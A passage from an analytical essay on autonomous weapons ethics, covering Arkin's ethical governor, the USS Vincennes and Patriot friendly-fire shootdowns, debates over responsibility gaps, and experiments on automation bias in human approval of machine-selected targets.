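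Arkin's first reason is that a machine has no need to preserve itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from more sensors than a person can, and faster. He also cites the Vincennes as a case of scenario fulfilment, in which people ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect, and argues that a machine need not do this.

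The argument about self-preservation does not apply to the Vincennes, where software would still have had a crew to protect. It fits an empty drone boat much better. But designers choose whether a machine protects itself, and a navy that has paid for a boat may well program it to do so.

The evidence that would have saved the airliner was scattered among the ship's main computer, a flight timetable, the frigate's crew and the pilot's conversations with air traffic control. Controllers had read out his transponder code over open radio before take-off. Software that combined all this could have identified the flight before it was halfway to the ship.

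Montgomery, the naval officer who studied Aegis, makes a similar argument about crewed ships. She expects human judgement to fail more often in tense places that are neither at peace nor at war, and thinks AI could help crews defend themselves and spare civilians. Her condition is that people can predict what the AI will do and trace why it did it.

### The ethical governor

Arkin did not want to rely on the machine's good behaviour. He proposed an "ethical governor", which he named after the device that James Watt used to stop steam engines running too fast. It is a separate piece of software between the part that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. Simplified, it works like this:

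1. The control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission information into statements that it can check, such as "the target is an enemy tank" or "the target is beside a hospital".
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, which programmers have coded from the law of war and the orders for the mission. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
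4. It then looks for a rule of engagement that calls for the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even though nothing forbids it.
5. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and searches for a combination that would destroy the target without excessive harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack passes every check, the weapon may fire.

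Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation in which an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The drone identified the fighters correctly, but a rule protecting such places blocked the attack.

The design is cautious because it holds fire by default. A soldier may shoot at something because no order forbids it, but the governor also requires a positive reason to fire. Fatigue doesn't affect its checks either.

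The governor's weakness is its second step. The prohibitions apply to the governor's description of the target, so if that description is wrong, the weapon can kill the wrong people even when every later check works perfectly. Arkin requires sufficient certainty about the target before the machine attacks, but that certainty comes from the same sensors and software that produced the description. The fifth step is also a problem because somebody has to decide how much civilian harm a given target justifies and express it as a number, and there is no such number in the law of war.

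### Would software have spared the airliner?

Suppose first that the governor had taken its data directly from the ship's main system, which showed an aircraft transmitting a civilian code and climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. A rule against attacking such aircraft would have blocked the shot. Fogarty concluded that Rogers himself might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

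But a navy might refuse to program that rule. Iranian military aircraft had sent civilian codes and flown along commercial routes, and Crowe pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry that an attacker might do both on purpose. If the rule protected every such aircraft, the enemy would soon learn to imitate an airliner.

If the governor had received the same mistaken code as the crew, it would have classified the aircraft as an F-14 that was flying straight at the ship during a battle and ignoring warnings. If programmers had coded the limit that Rogers announced, the ship would have fired at 20 miles, about 90 seconds sooner than it did. His air-defence officer asked to fire at that point. Rogers refused because the ship had detected no fighter radar, and he waited until the aircraft was within 13 miles, the maximum range of one of the missiles he feared. Even with a crew to protect in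 the middle of a battle, he showed some of the patience that Arkin hopes for from machines. In those 90 seconds, his ship or the Sides might have recognised the civilian code.

More sophisticated software would weigh the evidence instead of applying a fixed limit. Suppose one in ten aircraft that fly toward a warship during a gunfight is attacking, and that a military code multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. The result then depends on how much a steady climb lowers those odds.

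| Chance that the aircraft is attacking | Attackers climb steadily a third as often as harmless aircraft | Attackers climb steadily a twentieth as often |
|---|---|---|
| With the mistaken military code | 65% | 22% |
| Without it | 4% | 0.6% |

These figures are invented, but the officers who reviewed the case did disagree about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked in the last nine miles. General George Crist, who ordered the inquiry, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Software could not have settled the question from past data, because there was no record of how Iranian F-14s attacked ships. In this example the code also matters more than the altitude, so software that read the altitude perfectly but accepted the wrong code could still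 have killed everyone on the plane.

Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A simple alarm could also have alerted Rogers that his crew was reporting a dive while the radar showed a climb. Neither measure required giving the software control of the missiles.

### Which standard machines must meet

The argument from fewer errors starts from the fact that crews will sometimes kill innocent people by mistake. If software would make fewer such mistakes and defend the ship equally well, letting it decide would result in fewer innocent deaths. A navy may therefore do so, and perhaps must.

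The claim about software is still unproven. No navy or company appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that gave people and an autonomous weapon the same sensor data on crowded traffic and compared how often each chose the wrong target. BAE's comparison of its gun with a former Royal Marine measured aim. People still make this kind of mistake. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* reports the official finding that an Iranian air-defence unit misidentified a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 and shot it down about six minutes after take-off. But we can't calculate an error rate from famous disasters, because nobody publishes the number of aircraft that crews identified correctly.

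Even with good figures, it isn't obvious which crew the software would have to outperform. Two crews tracked Flight 655 with nearly the same data, and the captain of one of them judged it harmless. The software should also be compared with crews that have a good alarm. If crews alone made ten fatal mistakes in some period, software alone made five, and crews with a good alarm made two, the software's advantage over unaided crews would not justify letting it fire. Under the duty of precautions, too, it is not enough for the software to do better than a crew that skipped a feasible check. But adding a person does not always help, because people can defer too readily to a machine's advice.

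The error rate per encounter can also be misleading. Suppose software halves that rate, and a navy, needing fewer trained crews, sends out three times as many armed boats. If each boat has as many encounters as before, the navy will kill 50 percent more innocent people.

The two crews in 1988 could disagree, but a hundred boats running the same software will tend to misread the same aircraft in the same way until somebody finds the fault. An enemy who finds it first can exploit it repeatedly. Even if such a fleet made fewer mistakes than human crews on average, it could do far more harm in a single day.

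Some philosophers suspect a double standard in asking machines for explanations that people often cannot give themselves, an argument Müller (2020) cites in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Vincennes's operators, for example, could not explain why they had seen the airliner descending when the tapes recorded its climb second by second. Still, it is reasonable to ask more of software, because its makers have years to test it.

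The official response to the shooting also shows why human error is a poor benchmark. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. In *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the ICAO council attributes the accident to "errors in identification". McCarthy reads the ICAO inquiry as finding the crew's mistake reasonable in the circumstances. Whether or not these verdicts were too kind, they allowed for haste and fear, as the Navy later did for the Rappahannock's gunner. Software designers cannot claim the same allowance.

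If software that fired without human approval killed fewer innocent people than any other feasible arrangement, a navy that refused to use it would be seriously at fault. Arkin has argued that using such weapons could then become a moral imperative, though he also supported a moratorium until they meet that standard. People who believe a human must make every decision to kill would reject the software however few mistakes it made. Their objection seems weaker for the passengers of Flight 655 than for people a weapon is meant to kill. Nobody on the Vincennes meant to kill civilians, and the passengers most needed to be identified correctly, whether by a person or a machine.

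An obligation to let software stop a shot is easier to defend than an obligation to let it fire one. Software that could only block human fire could not shoot anyone by mistake, though a crew might die if it blocked a shot they needed. The captain could be allowed to override it after seeing which rule it had applied and why.

Software should therefore fire on its own only when it would do better than any combination of people and software that time allows. When a missile is a few seconds from the hull, there may be no time to involve a person. Rogers had more than three and a half minutes, which was enough time for an alarm to alert him that the aircraft was climbing.

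## Patriot missiles in 2003: who is responsible when the machine is wrong

Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers of American Patriot missile batteries showed incoming missiles where there were only friendly aircraft, and the crews trusted them. Three airmen died, and the military punished nobody. These errors began with the computers, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data. Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The Patriot deaths are a good test of that claim, because investigators worked out in some detail who had controlled what.

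A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it normally takes orders from a battalion headquarters. In semi-automatic mode the operators must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless they stop it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on such systems for the US Army for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after Patriots seemed to do well in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct each step of the defence.

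### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence.

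A person therefore approved the shot, but on very little evidence. The software classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered the query, so the missing reply had already helped to produce the symbol. When the crew treated the missing reply as confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

The inquiry found eight contributory factors. Its summary names no individuals, but most of the factors were within some group's control.

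| What the inquiry blamed | Who could probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not the few Iraq might have | The software's designers, and the officers who sent it to Iraq unchanged |
| The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | The commanders who wrote the rules |
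| The Army had trained crews to react fast and trust the system, not to spot false alarms | The Army's trainers |
| The battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States | Whoever put it into action without the equipment |
| Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
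| The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed | The designers of the installation |
| The published route home did not allow for the positions of the Patriots | The airspace planners |
| Instructions for flying without a working IFF were misleading | The people who wrote them |

Any one of several changes would have saved the Tornado. A reply to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the computer from misclassifying it. If the crew had held fire longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed during the descent.

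According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew. Nobody was charged or disciplined.

### The Navy F/A-18

Ten days later Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. In his last e-mail home, he had named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries (UPI, 2003).

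Commanders had already tried to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second chance to check the target. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the crews to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and detected White's jet instead.

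Nobody seems to have published how long the operators had to decide. White's father said in interviews that his son had less than ten seconds after seeing two missiles launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command instead found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. Hawley's account seems more reliable on the mechanism, since he studied the inquiry's papers for the Army and explains how an interceptor meant for a ballistic missile came to hit an aircraft. In both accounts, the operators believed there was a missile when there was none.

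The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. If two radars each independently produce a false missile track once in 1,000 hours, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. If the same aircraft or interference causes the errors in both, they may be wrong together almost as often as either is wrong alone. Agreement between two drone boats running the same software would be weak evidence for the same reason.

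An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News, but it announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' permission to fire, stopped them from firing without its approval for each shot, even in self-defence.

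### Errors that the Army could have expected

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, of which Patriots shot down two, or about one in 20,000. But American Patriots engaged only eleven targets in the whole war, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and these two aircraft, so nearly one in five targets was friendly. Harmless traffic far outnumbered the attackers, as it did with small boats off Dubai. The Tornado was the only one of the eleven targets classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the one time a crew acted on that classification, it was wrong.

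Many people had known about the danger. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had revealed the software's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that designers did not fully correct it and the information did not reach the crews' training. The crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch such errors. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track friendly and enemy aircraft.

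Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. One of the investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have some alternative. For an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on the operating manual. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described.

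A machine that keeps learning does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The building's owner did nothing wrong, and nobody had enough control to be responsible. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society will have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

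Robert Sparrow, who later wrote about armed boats with George Lucas, reached the opposite conclusion about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.
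2. The programmers are not responsible, because the weapon acted on beliefs and aims that it formed after they built it.
3. The commander is not responsible either, since it was the weapon that chose the target.
4. Nor can anyone sensibly hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.

Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

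Sparrow bases his opening premise on respect. He argues that if nobody will take responsibility for killing an enemy, the killers are treating that enemy like vermin. He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that no court could try war crimes without someone to hold responsible. He accepts that individual accidents may be nobody's fault, but he objects to a kind of weapon for which this would be typical.

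### The same steps applied to the Tornado

The two dead airmen were allies of the people who killed them, but their families were owed an answer at least as much as an enemy's family would be. It is less clear that a weapon is forbidden whenever nobody can be held responsible for its mistakes. Suppose pilots in 2003 could have chosen between the actual Patriot, which shot down about one flight in 20,000, and a learning version that made half as many mistakes but left nobody to blame for them. Many would surely have chosen the safer version. Sparrow could reply that pilots can accept that arrangement for themselves, while enemy soldiers and fishermen never agreed to it. Still, a fisherman might also prefer the smaller risk. Responsibility matters a great deal, but it seems wrong to require it no matter how many lives could be saved without it.

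The step about programmers fails in the Tornado case. People wrote the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the RAF inquiry could examine them and conclude they were too broad for Iraq. Matthias himself says that engineers can inspect and correct a system built from explicit rules, but not the information spread across a neural network.

The commander's responsibility is harder for everyone to settle. Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem until war becomes too fast for human approval. A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, and the official finding was still that no one had been negligent. Someone who approves an attack takes part in the killing, but that does not make them blameworthy if the Army has taught them to trust a symbol and given them a minute to decide.

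The Army could change the Patriot's software, but this would repair the machine rather than punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that there can be reasons to punish a sufficiently sophisticated robot. There are no such reasons to punish a system that applies a list of criteria.

Sparrow could accept all of this, because he had much more independent machines in mind. His later *Robots and respect* (2016) also provisionally concedes that the criticisms considered up to that point in the paper do not rule out autonomous weapons in limited roles against particular sorts of targets.

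Others think the original argument fails even for the machines he imagined. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects as incoherent the idea of a weapon that truly makes decisions but is not responsible for them. If the weapon really decides, it can be blamed, and if it does not, people are making the decisions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly insist that machines do not decide or choose but "execute processes". Schieman goes furthest in *The Soldier’s Share*, holding that the existing morality of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

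These replies address Sparrow's picture of a weapon with its own reasons, but not Matthias's point about control. Even if a drone boat decides nothing, its neural network may misclassify a trawler in a way that none of its makers could have predicted. A navy can stop the network from learning at sea by fixing its settings before the boat leaves port. That prevents the changes Matthias worried about, but people still can't read the network like a list of criteria. They can control how often it makes mistakes and where they use it, and the more promising replies build on those two forms of control.

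### Answering for the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because the commander could have prevented it by not deploying the weapon. On this view, a commander can be responsible for a particular death without having foreseen it, just as a drunk driver can be responsible without knowing whom he would hit. The ICRC's position that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon fits this view well.

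In the Tornado's case, somebody sent the battery into action before its communications equipment had arrived, with criteria that did not fit the enemy and without the codes for one of the friendly signals. That person controlled whether the battery was there. The risk was also foreseeable, at least to the Army as an institution, and White's e-mail suggests it was obvious to pilots. But the test results had not reached the crews' training, so an officer in the field may not have known about them. If so, he has an excuse, and much of the blame moves to whoever knew and failed to tell him. The reply therefore works only if commanders learn how often and under what conditions a weapon fails.

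It also means that commanders are blamed for accepting a risk rather than for the deaths that result. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, and most of them hit nobody by mistake, but any commander who accepted the same risk as the battery that shot down the Tornado was just as reckless or as reasonable. Some people will find this fair, though the families of the two men who died may feel that it treats their deaths as bad luck.

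Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give the makers a larger share of the responsibility. In their view, the people who commission and regulate a weapon must set a tolerable failure rate, and engineers must keep the weapon within it. Someone has done a bad job if the weapon fails more often than that, but otherwise a particular death may be nobody's fault.

People already treat many dangerous machines this way, but whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what it measures. Two mistakes in 41,000 friendly flights might look tolerable for a weapon that stopped at least eight ballistic missiles, but two in eleven engagements plainly do not, and Hawley calls that rate "unacceptable". A pilot would care most about the risk per flight, which adds up to roughly one in 1,000 over 20 missions. Someone deciding whether to trust the next alarm needs the rate per engagement. Nobody appears to have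 announced a limit for either rate before the war, and officials cannot fairly judge the makers against a limit chosen after the deaths.

An acceptable error rate can also include deaths that were easy to prevent. Even if everyone had agreed to accept one mistaken shooting per 20,000 flights, the Army would still have wronged the Tornado's crew by leaving the criteria so broad, because it could easily have narrowed them to the missiles Iraq might possess. The makers of a drone boat should likewise answer for every easy and effective precaution they failed to take, even if the fleet stays below its permitted error rate.

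### Accepting responsibility beforehand

A navy could also appoint someone to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for a prestigious office. The person would need no other causal link to the weapon's actions.

If a general had accepted such a role for the Patriots, all three families would have known from the start who was responsible. Ships' captains already do something like this when they answer for a collision that happened while they were asleep. The arrangement might also have saved the Tornado, since a general who expected a mistaken shooting to end his career would have had a strong reason to ask why the codes were missing.

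Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If the general had no power over the software, the training or the deployment, punishing him would be little better than punishing a volunteer in place of a criminal. The proposal is much fairer if his office includes the power to keep the weapon switched off. But that power gives him some control over what happens, so his agreement is no longer all that connects him to the deaths. The proposal is then close to Himmelreich's, with the useful addition that everybody knows beforehand who is responsible.

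### Too many responsible people

The table above lists at least eight groups of people who could be held responsible for the loss of the Tornado, and several of them could have saved the aircraft by themselves. When the inquiry's summary came out, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Hawley likewise traces both incidents to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

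The involvement of eight groups does not reduce each group's blame to one-eighth. If two people each leave a gate unlocked and a child gets through both, neither is less at fault because of the other. But most of the faults that led to the shooting-down of the Tornado were ordinary, such as a late shipment or a misleading instruction, and none was as bad as its result. An inquiry that judges each person separately may therefore find that nobody did anything terrible, even though two people died.

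This seems a more realistic danger for drone boats than Sparrow's gap. A company trains the classifier, another supplies the radar, a naval office approves the tests, a lawyer reviews the rules, and an officer switches the boat on. Each can truthfully say that they relied on the others. A navy can reduce the problem before deployment by making one person answerable for each part, and another for whether the parts work together. Nobody appears to have been answerable for how the parts worked together in the batteries in Iraq. Commanders added the standby procedure to a weapon in automatic mode, and when the tactical director gave his order, the battery fired a missile he had not meant to fire.

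### Why blame falls on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish observed that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the closest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

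The Patriot cases only partly support her. Central Command disciplined no operators, and the RAF inquiry focused far more on criteria, equipment and planning than on the crew. But an Army board wanted to reprimand only the tactical director, who had given the last order under a procedure that made the mistake likely. Nobody seems to have proposed reprimanding anyone who had left the batteries in automatic mode or ignored the test results. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, also began by asking about the operators' "lack of vigilance". Hawley answered that they had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

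A more recent case shows how hard it is to tell displaced blame from deserved blame. After the Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). They also found that the ship had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and that its crew had not helped to plan that night's missions. It is fair to judge the captain's decision, but not in isolation, because others had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

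Requiring a person to approve attacks can make it more likely that the wrong person is blamed. If a navy requires an operator to approve each of a drone boat's attacks but allows ten seconds and shows only a red symbol, the operator mainly serves to take the blame for mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse, because the navy can predict that most operators will approve the attack. Hawley writes that officials have long considered such systems to be under human control when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The operator should answer for a mistake only to the extent that they had the time, information and training to catch it.

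### Blame, liability and explanation

Much of the dispute arises because people use "responsible" to mean several things. Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, moral accountability, public accountability, and the duty to prevent harm. For the Patriot deaths, the most useful distinction is between moral blame, legal liability, and the duty to explain.

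Moral blame depends on what people knew and could have done. On the evidence above, the Tornado's crew deserves little blame, and those who knew about the misclassifications and did nothing about them deserve more.

A criminal court usually has to find intent, recklessness or negligence, so it will rarely convict a crew that honestly follows its rules of engagement. But a state can compensate a family without finding anyone guilty, as the US Navy did when it paid the family of the fisherman killed off Dubai even though it had cleared the gunner. A state could close a gap in compensation by promising to pay for every wrongful death its autonomous weapons cause. This would also give it a financial reason to keep mistakes rare, though a weak one at about $9,200 a death.

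The duty to explain remains even when nobody is guilty and everyone has received compensation. Britain met that duty to the Tornado's crew fairly well, though slowly. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes 12 months of delay to a study of the aircraft's IFF and to trouble getting American data in a format that British systems could read. Telling the next of kin took another two months. The families then got an account of what had gone wrong at each stage.

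White's family waited more than 20 months for a summary that, according to The Washington Post, did not explain how operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. His father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible or want anyone punished. The military could have given him a full explanation without accusing anybody. Survivors also want a full explanation. After the Gettysburg's missile narrowly missed a second jet, Seck reports, the jet's crew made their accounts public partly because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat.

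Armies can be as reluctant to assign blame when air defences fail to stop an attack. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026) reports that the US Army found such a failure in Kuwait but blamed no one. That may be right, provided the investigators say what failed and who has to fix it.

Modern AI makes such errors harder to explain. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, still takes up the question Matthias and Sparrow raised, whether it is unjustified to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous system errs. But the software has changed since they wrote, and Wood and Rebera point out that even the developers of large neural networks cannot reliably see how an input leads to an output. In 2003 the RAF inquiry could identify a criterion that was too broad. After a similar error by a neural network, investigators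 might know only that the network had classified a Tornado as a missile.

Wood and Rebera would rely on the practical judgement of the people who deploy opaque systems, who can recognise that a situation calls for caution even when no rule requires it. An experienced officer might have kept the Patriots out of automatic mode because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. But such judgement takes years to develop, and Hawley complains that the Army still moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Even officers with good judgement cannot use it to explain to a victim's family why the software made its mistake.

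Investigators can find part of the answer by replaying the encounter, if they have the sensor recordings and the exact version of the software. They can change the target's speed, its heading or the missing reply one at a time and see which change alters the classification. They also need to know who approved the settings and what the tests had found. Some legislative proposals would require militaries to keep such records. A drone boat would have to send its recordings ashore as it makes them, or they may be lost if it sinks.

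## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

A navy that puts a person in the loop relies on that person to refuse some of the attacks the software proposes. If the operator approves everything, the drone boat will fire at the same craft it would have fired at alone, but a few seconds later. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to refuse. Psychologists have studied how often people overrule a machine that is wrong, and their findings bear on whether approval protects anyone.

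In the earlier example, the software flagged about 110 of 10,000 approaching boats. About 10 of the flagged boats were attackers and 100 were harmless. How useful a human approver is depends on how many of the false alarms they reject and how many real attackers they reject by mistake.

| Approver | Harmless boats fired on | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 10 |
| Rejects half of the false alarms and one in ten of the attackers | 50 | 9 |
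| Rejects nine in ten of the false alarms and one in ten of the attackers | 10 | 9 |

The approver in the second row is mediocre, but still spares 50 crews while missing one attack. Approval is worthless only if the person cannot tell false alarms from real ones, or can but approves the software's targets anyway.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice from a robot that had no information about the targets. Each participant saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, which meant enemies, and four with a tilde, which meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate how sure they were. After the robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered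 again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

Everyone did this 12 times. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, disagreed half the time, regardless of the right answer. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could avoid causing deaths by never firing.

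| | Experiment 1 (135 students) | Experiment 2 (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted would have done better by tossing a coin.

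The robot's appearance made little difference to how persuasive it was. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the second experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65.1%. A red symbol on an operator's screen might therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

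People changed their minds mostly when they were unsure. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, and those who changed it at about 49. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A navy should therefore not treat an operator's certainty as evidence that the software is right. More encouragingly, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

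Whether it is foolish to defer to a machine depends on the machine. Because this robot disagreed at random, it was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct answer, which happened in roughly 70% of disagreements in the first experiment. Participants could not discover this, since nobody told them which answers were correct. If the adviser had been right 95% of the time and its mistakes had been independent of theirs, it would have been right in about 88% of disagreements, and deferring to it would have been sensible. It is worrying that people gave so much weight to an adviser whose quality they could not judge. If operators do the same, their approval adds little protection beyond what the software provides.

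Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to imitate real targeting. Their participants were students and online volunteers, and the task tested memory more than recognition. Participants could also view the last photograph for as long as they wanted and had no time limit on their final choice, so the results do not measure split-second approval. Time pressure might make people defer more, but this experiment did not test that.

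Participants also had nothing to check the robot's answer against once the symbol had gone, whereas a patrol boat operator with a camera can look for nets on the deck. This difference may matter just as much.

### When people can check the advice

People deferred less in experiments that let them check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

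The study looked for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. They may be right, but these figures measure only how often people switched, and switching is not a mistake when the advice is correct.

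Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice switched their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. An operator who can recognize a local trawler is probably harder to mislead than one who knows only what the software displays.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They used only the easier trials, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. Since about half of the advice was wrong, wrong advice led cadets to switch roughly 8% of the time and civilians roughly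 18%.

Those figures are much lower than Holbrook's, but they include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, whereas Holbrook counted only disagreements. If participants did as well in these trials as in practice, where cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%, wrong advice changed a correct answer about one time in ten for cadets and one in three for civilians. The cadets' result does weigh against Holbrook's, but the civilians' result is not very reassuring, especially as they had something to check the advice against.

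Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the gap between the cadets and the civilians. This is plausible because the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and attitudes to AI. But the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, and the experiment did not vary training, so it cannot show which part of a cadet's education helped, if any did.

Their other main finding is less convincing. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the AI was right in only about half the trials, so 45% would mean that almost nobody took good advice. The figure apparently includes everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, even if the AI had just confirmed it, so it is a poor measure of how often people distrust a machine that is correct.

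People sometimes disregard good data. The crew of the Vincennes believed the airliner was diving while their own computer recorded it climbing. A navy that constantly warned its operators about automation bias might cause more of these mistakes.

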